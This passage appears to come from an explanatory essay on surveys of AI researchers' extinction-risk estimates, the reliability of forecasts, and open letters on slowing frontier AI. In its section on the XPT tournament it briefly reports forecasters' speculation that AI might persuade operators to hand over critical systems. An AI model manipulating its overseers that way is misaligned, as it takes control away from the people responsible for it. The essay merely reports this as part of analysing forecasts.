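The team put worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control in a separate category, alignment and control, which had 4.0% of the answers. Disempowerment was another category, with 1.0%. An answer could be in more than one category, so between 4.0% and 8.4% of people gave an answer in at least one of these three. That range is a fairer comparison with ESPAI's questions, which cover disempowerment and loss of control as well as extinction, although some worries about alignment are about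 ordinary errors rather than catastrophes.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam also says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, adds that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. Some may have been thinking of spam and others of engineered pandemics, so the categories don't measure how severe a harm they had in mind.

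### How one person can fit both results

Suppose a researcher called Ana puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. She thinks more about AI-generated lies distorting elections, which she is nearly certain will happen in the next few years, than about any other AI risk. Ana answers "10%" to ESPAI's main question, which puts her among the 47% in that survey. She answers "misinformation" to the UCL question, so she is not among the 3% there.

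Her colleague Ben puts the chance of extinction at 0.5%. He thinks people can repair every other harm from AI, so he names extinction as his greatest worry. He would be among the 3% but not the 47%. A person's top worry can't be converted into a probability, because it depends on how bad, how likely and how close each danger seems, and on what else there is to worry about.

Respondents like Ana exist. In ESPAI, 86% of the people who rated a list of 11 scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues chose these people at random, so about 47% of them should have put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Those shares add up to 133%, so at least about a third of the group must have done both.

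The answers about misinformation also show how much the format matters. In one survey, 86% of researchers were worried about it when they could rate each danger separately, but in the other, only 8.8% named it when they had to choose one thing. Researchers can worry about a danger without choosing it over all others, so some headlines were wrong to suggest from the 3.4% that the other 96.6% are unconcerned about extinction.

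Another UCL result can be misread in the same way. Only 9% of researchers said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, while 87% said the benefits outweigh the risks or the two are balanced. Ana might well be in the second group if she expects AI to cure diseases and make most people richer. Nearly half of the optimists in ESPAI gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so a favourable view of AI overall does not imply a low estimate of the risk.

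The UCL survey does show that existential risk was not the main concern of most of the AI researchers who replied in 2024. So few mentioned it that the result is evidence against the claim that the field is preoccupied with extinction. Among the 51% of respondents who thought that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

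### What each team says about the other's survey

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. They argue that this assumes researchers have privileged knowledge of the future, and that the results hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. They also say that ESPAI's framing excludes other ideas of what the risks are, and note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series.

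The first objection is fair, as ESPAI's team partly concedes. The second applies more to headlines that quote only a median than to the survey, whose full set of answers shows the diversity clearly. A question that lets people name only one worry also hides diversity, because it leaves out their other worries. ESPAI's extinction questions don't leave room for other ideas of risk, but its list of 11 scenarios covered misinformation, inequality, bias and authoritarian control.

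AI Impacts in turn considers the UCL survey's methods worse in most relevant ways. In its 2025 FAQ, it compares the UCL survey's 4% response rate with its own 15%, and says the UCL team appears not to have reported any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. It also criticizes the team for not being transparent about how it chose whom to survey, and for excluding about 20% of completed surveys.

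The 15% and 4% response rates aren't directly comparable. The 15% includes everyone who answered at least one ESPAI question, while the 4% includes only people whose completed surveys the UCL team analysed. If both surveys count everyone who reached the end, the rates are 14% and 5.3%. ESPAI still had a much higher rate, probably in part because it paid participants.

O'Donovan and colleagues answer some of the other complaints in their 2026 paper. They explain how they built their list, and say that they included only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which presumably accounts for the excluded 20%. The criticism about nonresponse still stands, because they acknowledge that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative but don't compare them with people who didn't reply. If researchers who worry about extinction were half as likely as others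 to answer a UCL survey, or twice as likely, the 3.4% would be off by about a factor of two, but existential risk would still be the top worry of a small minority.

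## Whether the answers are good evidence about the risk

Even if every AI researcher had answered ESPAI, the wording had swayed nobody, and the median was still 5%, the survey could be a poor guide to the risk. It would record perfectly what researchers think, but researchers can sincerely agree on something false, as medical researchers did for about thirty years when they believed that stomach acid caused ulcers.

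Some people who give these estimates doubt that anyone can justify one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Many doubtful estimates can together be good evidence if people err in different directions for unrelated reasons. Estimates also deserve more weight if they come from people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. Both conditions are hard to meet for forecasts of human extinction.

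### How many independent opinions a survey contains

If a thousand people judge the length of a bridge by eye, some will guess too high and others too low, so the average will probably be close. But if they all copy the length from one faulty map, the average will be as wrong as the map. Errors are independent when knowing one person's error doesn't help to predict another's.

The middle 90% of answers to ESPAI's main extinction question range from 0% to 70%, so many of them must be badly wrong. AI Impacts concedes this but points out that the group's combined answer could still be accurate. Its accuracy depends largely on how independent the individual errors are.

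An error here is the gap between a respondent's answer and the probability that the available evidence best supports. Suppose everyone's errors have the same variance, s², and the average correlation between two people's errors is r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everybody makes the same error. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent answers would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that would be as reliable as the whole survey:

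effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023. If r is 0.1, the bottom of the fraction is 278.7 and the effective number is about 10.

| Average correlation between errors (r) | Effective number of independent opinions among 2,778 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,778 |
| 0.001 | About 736 |
| 0.01 | About 97 |
| 0.1 | About 10 |
| 0.5 | About 2 |

With r at 0.1, doubling the number of respondents would still give about 10 independent opinions, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, however large the survey.

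Nobody knows the true r, because researchers can't measure the errors without knowing the right answer. They can't work it out from the spread of the answers either, because an error that everyone shares shifts every answer equally and leaves the spread unchanged. On the main extinction question, where the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, a shared error of around 8 points would make r about 0.1. The margin of error around the mean of 16.2% would then be about 15 points instead of 1.2.

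### Influences that respondents share

Some shared influences could make the estimates too high. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that people who enter the field because they believe AI can change the world then work with colleagues who share that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably worry that it will do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that among AI safety researchers, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Asking for percentages may also raise everyone's answers, as it seems to have done when college graduates answered first in percentages and later in odds.

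Other influences could make the estimates too low. Researchers whose income and reputation depend on AI have a motive to believe their work is safe. People may also dismiss a catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened. If researchers expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, they may underestimate dangers that only more capable systems would pose.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. They argue that people who want governments to restrict AI carry the burden of proof and so must answer the concerns about inflated estimates. This may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but someone who just wants to know how large the risk is has to consider errors in both directions.

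Published estimates are another shared influence, and they could push answers up or down. A respondent who has read that experts say 5% may start from that figure and adjust it slightly. If many respondents do this, later surveys will show closer agreement even though nobody has new evidence. That agreement would fail Boaz Miller's test, which requires shared knowledge to be the best explanation for a consensus.

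### Why nobody can check the forecasts directly

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30% chance of rain. We can trust a forecaster with a well-calibrated record even if they can't explain how they arrived at their next forecast.

According to Harford, the usual way to test forecasters, developed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is to choose an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. Humanity's survival until 2100 also wouldn't show that a forecast of 5% was too high.

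Forecasters' success on other questions is only indirect evidence that their estimates of AI extinction risk are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe the forecaster, because predicting elections is too different from predicting alien landings. They argue that extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have a record of predicting.

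They also argue that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate very small risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by no more than one percentage point.

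Luck outweighs such a small difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), it would take around a trillion.

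Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating such risks is "simply empirically undetectable". This is too strong, because the result depends on testing people mostly with events that aren't rare. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated one-in-a-million events, probably none of them will happen. If the forecaster's estimates were right, there would be only a 0.7% chance of that, so 500 events would be enough to detect the habit. However, a forecaster who passed this test on earthquakes and plane crashes would still have no record on AI.

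The logarithmic score can also encourage people to exaggerate. Anyone who puts an event at 0% gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of the range. This can't explain the ESPAI results, because nobody scored the respondents.

### What months of argument changed

The best indirect evidence comes from XPT, a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They had months to study the questions, while ESPAI's respondents typically spent about 16 minutes on a whole survey.

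Participants exchanged written arguments and could earn money for persuading others. Because nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring on some questions, including the effects of COVID-19 policies. It relies on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder, which may not happen when there is little evidence.

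| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI specialists' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but at least a quarter of the specialists gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster.

Discussion did little to close the gap. The tournament's report, quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, says "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found that hardly anyone had used a quantitative model. People speculated, for example, about whether AI might persuade operators to hand over critical systems, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

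The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller project in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from general differences in how the two groups see the world, not from particular facts about AI.

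If capable people examine the same arguments for months and still disagree this much, the arguments probably don't settle the question. That is a reason to distrust any single estimate, including a low one.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

XPT participants also forecast near-term events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

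| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
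| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Most people in both groups were wrong in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts of this kind would not have corrected the error.

The AI specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI progress do not show that they were also right to give a higher risk of extinction. In the same tournament, climate specialists were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

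Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This weakens a claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote a year earlier that if we trust either group on AI risk, it should be the superforecasters. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical member of each did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

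Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so people's errors partly canceled out on many of the short-range questions. But the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and their estimates of the long-term risks. A reader therefore can't use these results to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

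Events may be changing forecasters' minds more than argument did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts made in mid-2025 and spring 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them shrank by about half in nine months. The scale measures AI's impact, good or bad, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the groups now agree more about extinction.

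### A worried group's forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. About three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. The forecasters were much more worried than ESPAI's respondents, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence.

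| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
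| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others and well below the result on Cybench. The group did worse on events outside the laboratory, expecting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Extinction would also be an event outside the laboratory, and would depend on what people and governments did as well as on what AI systems could do.

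The group also gave a median chance of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating, from "medium" to "high", of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did so. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but one case can't show that the forecast was bad, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate overall in their forecasts for the next year than those who expected it later. As in XPT, short-range accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-range view was right.

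### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

In May and June 2026, LEAP's ninth survey asked about AI catastrophes under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, AI will be a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI will match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these median answers from experts:

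| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within five years. Most people could survive that, so a 10% estimate for catastrophe is not a 10% estimate for extinction. The figures also can't be directly compared with ESPAI's, because ESPAI counts permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies.

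All the figures in the table are conditional. The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely that is. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 10% and 2% figures for 2100 and ignores intermediate speeds of progress. If she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, her overall estimate is 2.8% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%). If she raises that chance to 50%, her estimate rises to 6%.

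Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the risk, if they believe faster progress makes AI more dangerous. The conditional figures could also be wrong, and forecasts of benchmark scores cannot test them.

Participants in the same survey also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, so superforecasters don't give low probabilities to everything bad that AI might do. Forecasts like these can be scored within a few decades at most.

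Some researchers hope to use smaller disasters to estimate the risk of larger ones. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. But in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend in deaths caused by AI would be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. There are too few such deaths to show a clear trend, and they come from today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

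### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past events, as insurers do when they use the accident records of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. None of these helps to resolve the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

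A reliable theory can take the place of past events as evidence about a risk. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. No such theory exists for the inventions and political decisions that an AI catastrophe depends on.

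That leaves personal judgment, which we can trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, and nobody has one. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers guesses that seem more scientific than they are. They single out surveys like ESPAI and say policymakers should ignore the combined figures.

The errors matter when someone uses the numbers to calculate expected deaths. Multiplying a 1% risk by eight billion lives gives 80 million expected deaths, which could justify almost any restriction on AI. A risk of 0.01% gives 800,000. If the evidence can't distinguish between these probabilities, the calculation can't determine how much a government should spend or forbid.

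Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject this principle, or think it doesn't apply when the possible harm is so large.

They repeated the argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They recommended policies that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Their May 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, does not discuss probability estimates, but argues that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than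 those based on harms that have already occurred.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts much of the criticism but proposes asking for more numbers instead of none. Lohn imagines a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, so at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Someone who has to give a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, which hides how much they don't know.

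In the same way, a person who answers 25% to a question about extinction may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and, separately, against it. If most researchers said the evidence was weak on both sides, that would be important for a policymaker to know, though it would not settle what to do.

### Policy already relies on guesses

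The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI unregulated is betting that the danger is small or that regulation would do more harm, and one that restricts it is betting the opposite. AI Impacts argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

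Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, applies this argument to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an event with no precedent. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, asks how much the risk would increase. Stating a number makes disagreement easier to notice, since people understand phrases such as "very unlikely" differently.

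Hickman also gives an example where forecasts were useful despite conflicting expert opinion. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But these forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomatic statements week by week, and they found out within months whether they were right, while forecasters of extinction have much less evidence to work with.

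The reply shows that refusing to give a probability doesn't make a policy neutral, but it doesn't show that ESPAI's median is the guess to use. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says that studying the dangers more thoroughly would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Its view of how far to rely on the 5% figure is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the dispute suggests.

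Choosing policies that work under many different risk estimates would avoid part of the problem, but those estimates have to include high ones as well as low ones. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". A reader commented under the essay that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Some policies can't meet both conditions. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that making powerful AI widely available could strengthen society's defences if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government deciding whether to allow this still has to judge which danger is more likely.

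### Refuting the belief that nobody is worried

The surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of how likely extinction is. AI Impacts notes that the public could feel reassured if nobody working in AI were worried, but about 1,560 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The survey can disprove the claim that no researchers are worried even if the estimates are inaccurate. If the true risk were zero, all 1,560 would be wrong, but they would still have been worried. The errors don't have to be independent either, since a person who took their opinion from a colleague still holds it. A consensus isn't needed, because one worried researcher would disprove the claim.

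Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to using the estimates to signal that some experts think the risk is significant, though they doubt that numbers help. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Some of the researchers who gave at least 5% may also consider themselves optimists, so it is safer to report the probability they gave than to call them all alarmed.

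About 1,140 researchers in the survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, so the opposite exaggeration, that everyone who works on AI puts it at 5% or higher, is also false.

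## Other ways of finding out what the field agrees on

Votes, open letters and interviews avoid some of the problems with asking for probabilities. Researchers who distrust every estimate of extinction risk, including their own, can still vote on whether AI companies should slow down, sign a statement they agree with, or tell an interviewer what worries them. But each method records a different kind of agreement, and none of the results can be used to confirm or correct ESPAI's median of 5%.

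### Votes on statements

In a vote, each person accepts or rejects a stated claim, so nobody has to pick a threshold after seeing the answers. An early example comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked NLP researchers to vote on a list of disputed statements, and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), better known as the NLP Community Metasurvey. Of the 480 respondents, 327 had published at least twice in three years at the field's main venues.

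Among these active researchers, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible", like "nontrivial", has no fixed threshold, so the 36% figure doesn't show how many researchers put the risk above any particular probability.

In ESPAI's 2022 round, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Most people would call a 10% chance plausible, yet only 36% agreed with the NLP statement. This may be because the two surveys reached different researchers, and because the NLP statement covered only this century and only catastrophes caused by AI systems' own decisions.

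The survey is called a metasurvey because respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On average, they guessed that 47% of the field would agree that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Researchers can evidently be badly wrong about what their field thinks, even on a technical question they discuss all the time. So a scientist who tells a journalist that "most of my colleagues" are worried about extinction, or that hardly any are, is a poor source for anyone's opinion but their own.

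### Votes on slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable systems). The article's summary does not name the survey or give its sample, question wording or any estimates of risk. Without those details, the result supports a claim about the people who answered, not about AI researchers in general.

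"Slowing or stopping" also combines two positions. A total of 55%, for example, could mean that 50% want to slow down and 5% want to stop, or the reverse, and a government would draw very different lessons from each. Sandle takes the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That is probably right, although ESPAI had already found plenty of unease among ordinary AI researchers in 2023.

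Earlier votes are not a reliable baseline for judging whether opinion has shifted. In UCL's 2024 survey, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% wanted to push ahead, according to Tech Brew (2025), leaving about three in ten who took neither side. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that ESPAI respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

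Anyone who wants to slow or stop AI should also reject developing it as quickly as possible, so within a single group, at least as many people should reject full speed as want a slowdown. Yet 40% rejected full speed in 2024, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping in 2026. Researchers may have become more cautious during those two years of rapid progress. But the 2026 respondents could also be a more worried group, or their question could have left less room for a neutral answer. Some people may also want to slow only the most advanced systems and not object to fast progress elsewhere.

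A majority can also favor slowing down without agreeing on why. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what risks AI poses and which ways of dealing with each are most promising. The paper predicts that such a survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though it might also reveal unexpected common ground. Nobody has run the survey, so this is a guess, but it is compatible with the November result.

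### Why a policy preference does not reveal a probability

Whether people want to slow AI down depends on how high they think the risk is, how much they think a slowdown would help, and what they think its downsides would be. Supporting a slowdown therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they think the risk is high.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development continues as it is, and r the fraction of that risk that a slowdown would remove. Let c be the loss from the slowdown, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about these quantities favours slowing down if p × r is greater than c. The table assumes c is 1%.

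| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Fraction of the risk a slowdown removes (r) | p × r | Favours a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | One half | 1.5% | Yes |
| 10% | One twentieth | 0.5% | No |
| 60% | One hundredth | 0.6% | No |

The least worried of these three people is the only one who favours a slowdown. People may also disagree about c, since a long delay to new medicines seems worse to someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon. And some will want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as jobs or misinformation, so their votes are not evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is.

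The person in the last row resembles one described in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign site for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page distinguishes people who give a high probability of doom because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from those who think the world could prevent it but won't. Both groups may answer 60% in a survey, but only the second has much reason to support a slowdown. The page also warns that if everyone mistakes the second view for the first, high estimates could discourage people from trying to prevent an avoidable disaster.

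At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A yes-or-no vote on slowing down would count them as supporters without recording their doubt.

### What a signature shows

Everyone who signs an open letter endorses the same published words, which makes a letter more exact than many polls. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* of May 2023, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

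The sentence is about priorities and gives no probability. A researcher who puts the risk at 50% can sign it, and so can one who puts it at 0.5%, because half a percent of eight billion lives is 40 million. Another researcher may put the risk at 5% and refuse to sign because he or she thinks the comparison with nuclear war will probably draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. The Center for AI Safety gave the statement the modest aim of making it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement showed that some of the most prominent people in the field share that concern.

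An open letter can't show what share of the field agrees with it, because nobody knows how many people read it and chose not to sign, and those who disagree have no way to say so. If AI Impacts had asked its 2023 respondents to sign a letter saying the risk is at least 5%, instead of surveying them, the public would have seen about 1,560 signatures and learned nothing about the roughly 1,140 researchers who put the risk lower.

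Researchers can overcome the limits of an open letter by asking a defined group whether they agree with its statement. The Harvard surveys did this with nearly the same sentence as the 2023 statement. Undergraduates and the audience of a talk answered differently, which a list of signatures could not have shown.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the automation of AI research. They wrote that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

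The number of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories depends on the date. When akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list on 28 July, it had 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. One version of the letter's page lists 1,171 and a later version lists 1,386. These totals don't show what share of the eligible employees who saw the letter signed it. For example, 1,171 signatures would be 23% if 5,000 had seen it, but under 5% if 25,000 had.

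The signatories are also not all scientists. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's head of public benefit. Outsiders can't check the expertise of the nearly one in four who were anonymous on 28 July. On the other hand, employees of these companies know more than most people about how close their employers are to automating research, and some of them risk their own income by supporting a slower pace. (A slowdown that applies to every company would cost each of them less than slowing down alone, so this is weaker as a sign of sincerity than it first appears.)

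*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) correctly describes the letter as a request for help in building tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", though news reports can easily overstate this request. Someone can oppose a slowdown today and still want the option of one later. The letter also doesn't mention extinction, so the signatures don't measure opinion on extinction risk.

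Some signatories added personal comments, which differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and argued that people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that *if* AI will be as transformational as electricity, society had better be intentional about introducing it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the description of the problem but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. They signed the same request but may not agree about the danger. Boaz Miller's first condition for a knowledge-based consensus is that scientists agree to the same thing and not just to the same words. It is therefore doubtful that the signatories meet this condition on anything beyond the request.

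John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different kind of reason for signing: to "establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If AI researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions as badly as the NLP researchers did, a public list can be useful even if it doesn't show what share of the field agrees. Each reader learns that at least this many colleagues agree, and that the others can see this too.

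### A demand for consensus that superintelligence is safe

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 100,000 people have signed, but anyone can sign, so the total does not show what scientists think.

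The October 2025 statement reverses the usual burden of proof. People who want restrictions on AI normally have to show that scientists agree it is dangerous, so disagreement helps the developers. Under the statement, developers would have to wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, so disagreement would keep them waiting.

The ESPAI answers fail both tests, because they show no consensus on either side of the 5% line, and many people would not call a 4% chance of catastrophe safe anyway. The lack of a scientific consensus on extinction risk doesn't by itself settle whether to permit or forbid anything, because that depends on which side has to prove its case.

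Drug regulators already use the stricter rule, requiring a company to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. One objection is that companies can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers, but no one can test superintelligence without building it, so the ban might never end. Supporters of the ban can reply that engineers show a bridge is safe before anyone crosses it because they have a theory of how bridges fail, and that if AI researchers have no such theory, that is a reason to wait. The signatories don't say who would count as a relevant scientist or how broad the consensus would have to be, and either choice could determine the outcome.

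### Interviews with 25 researchers

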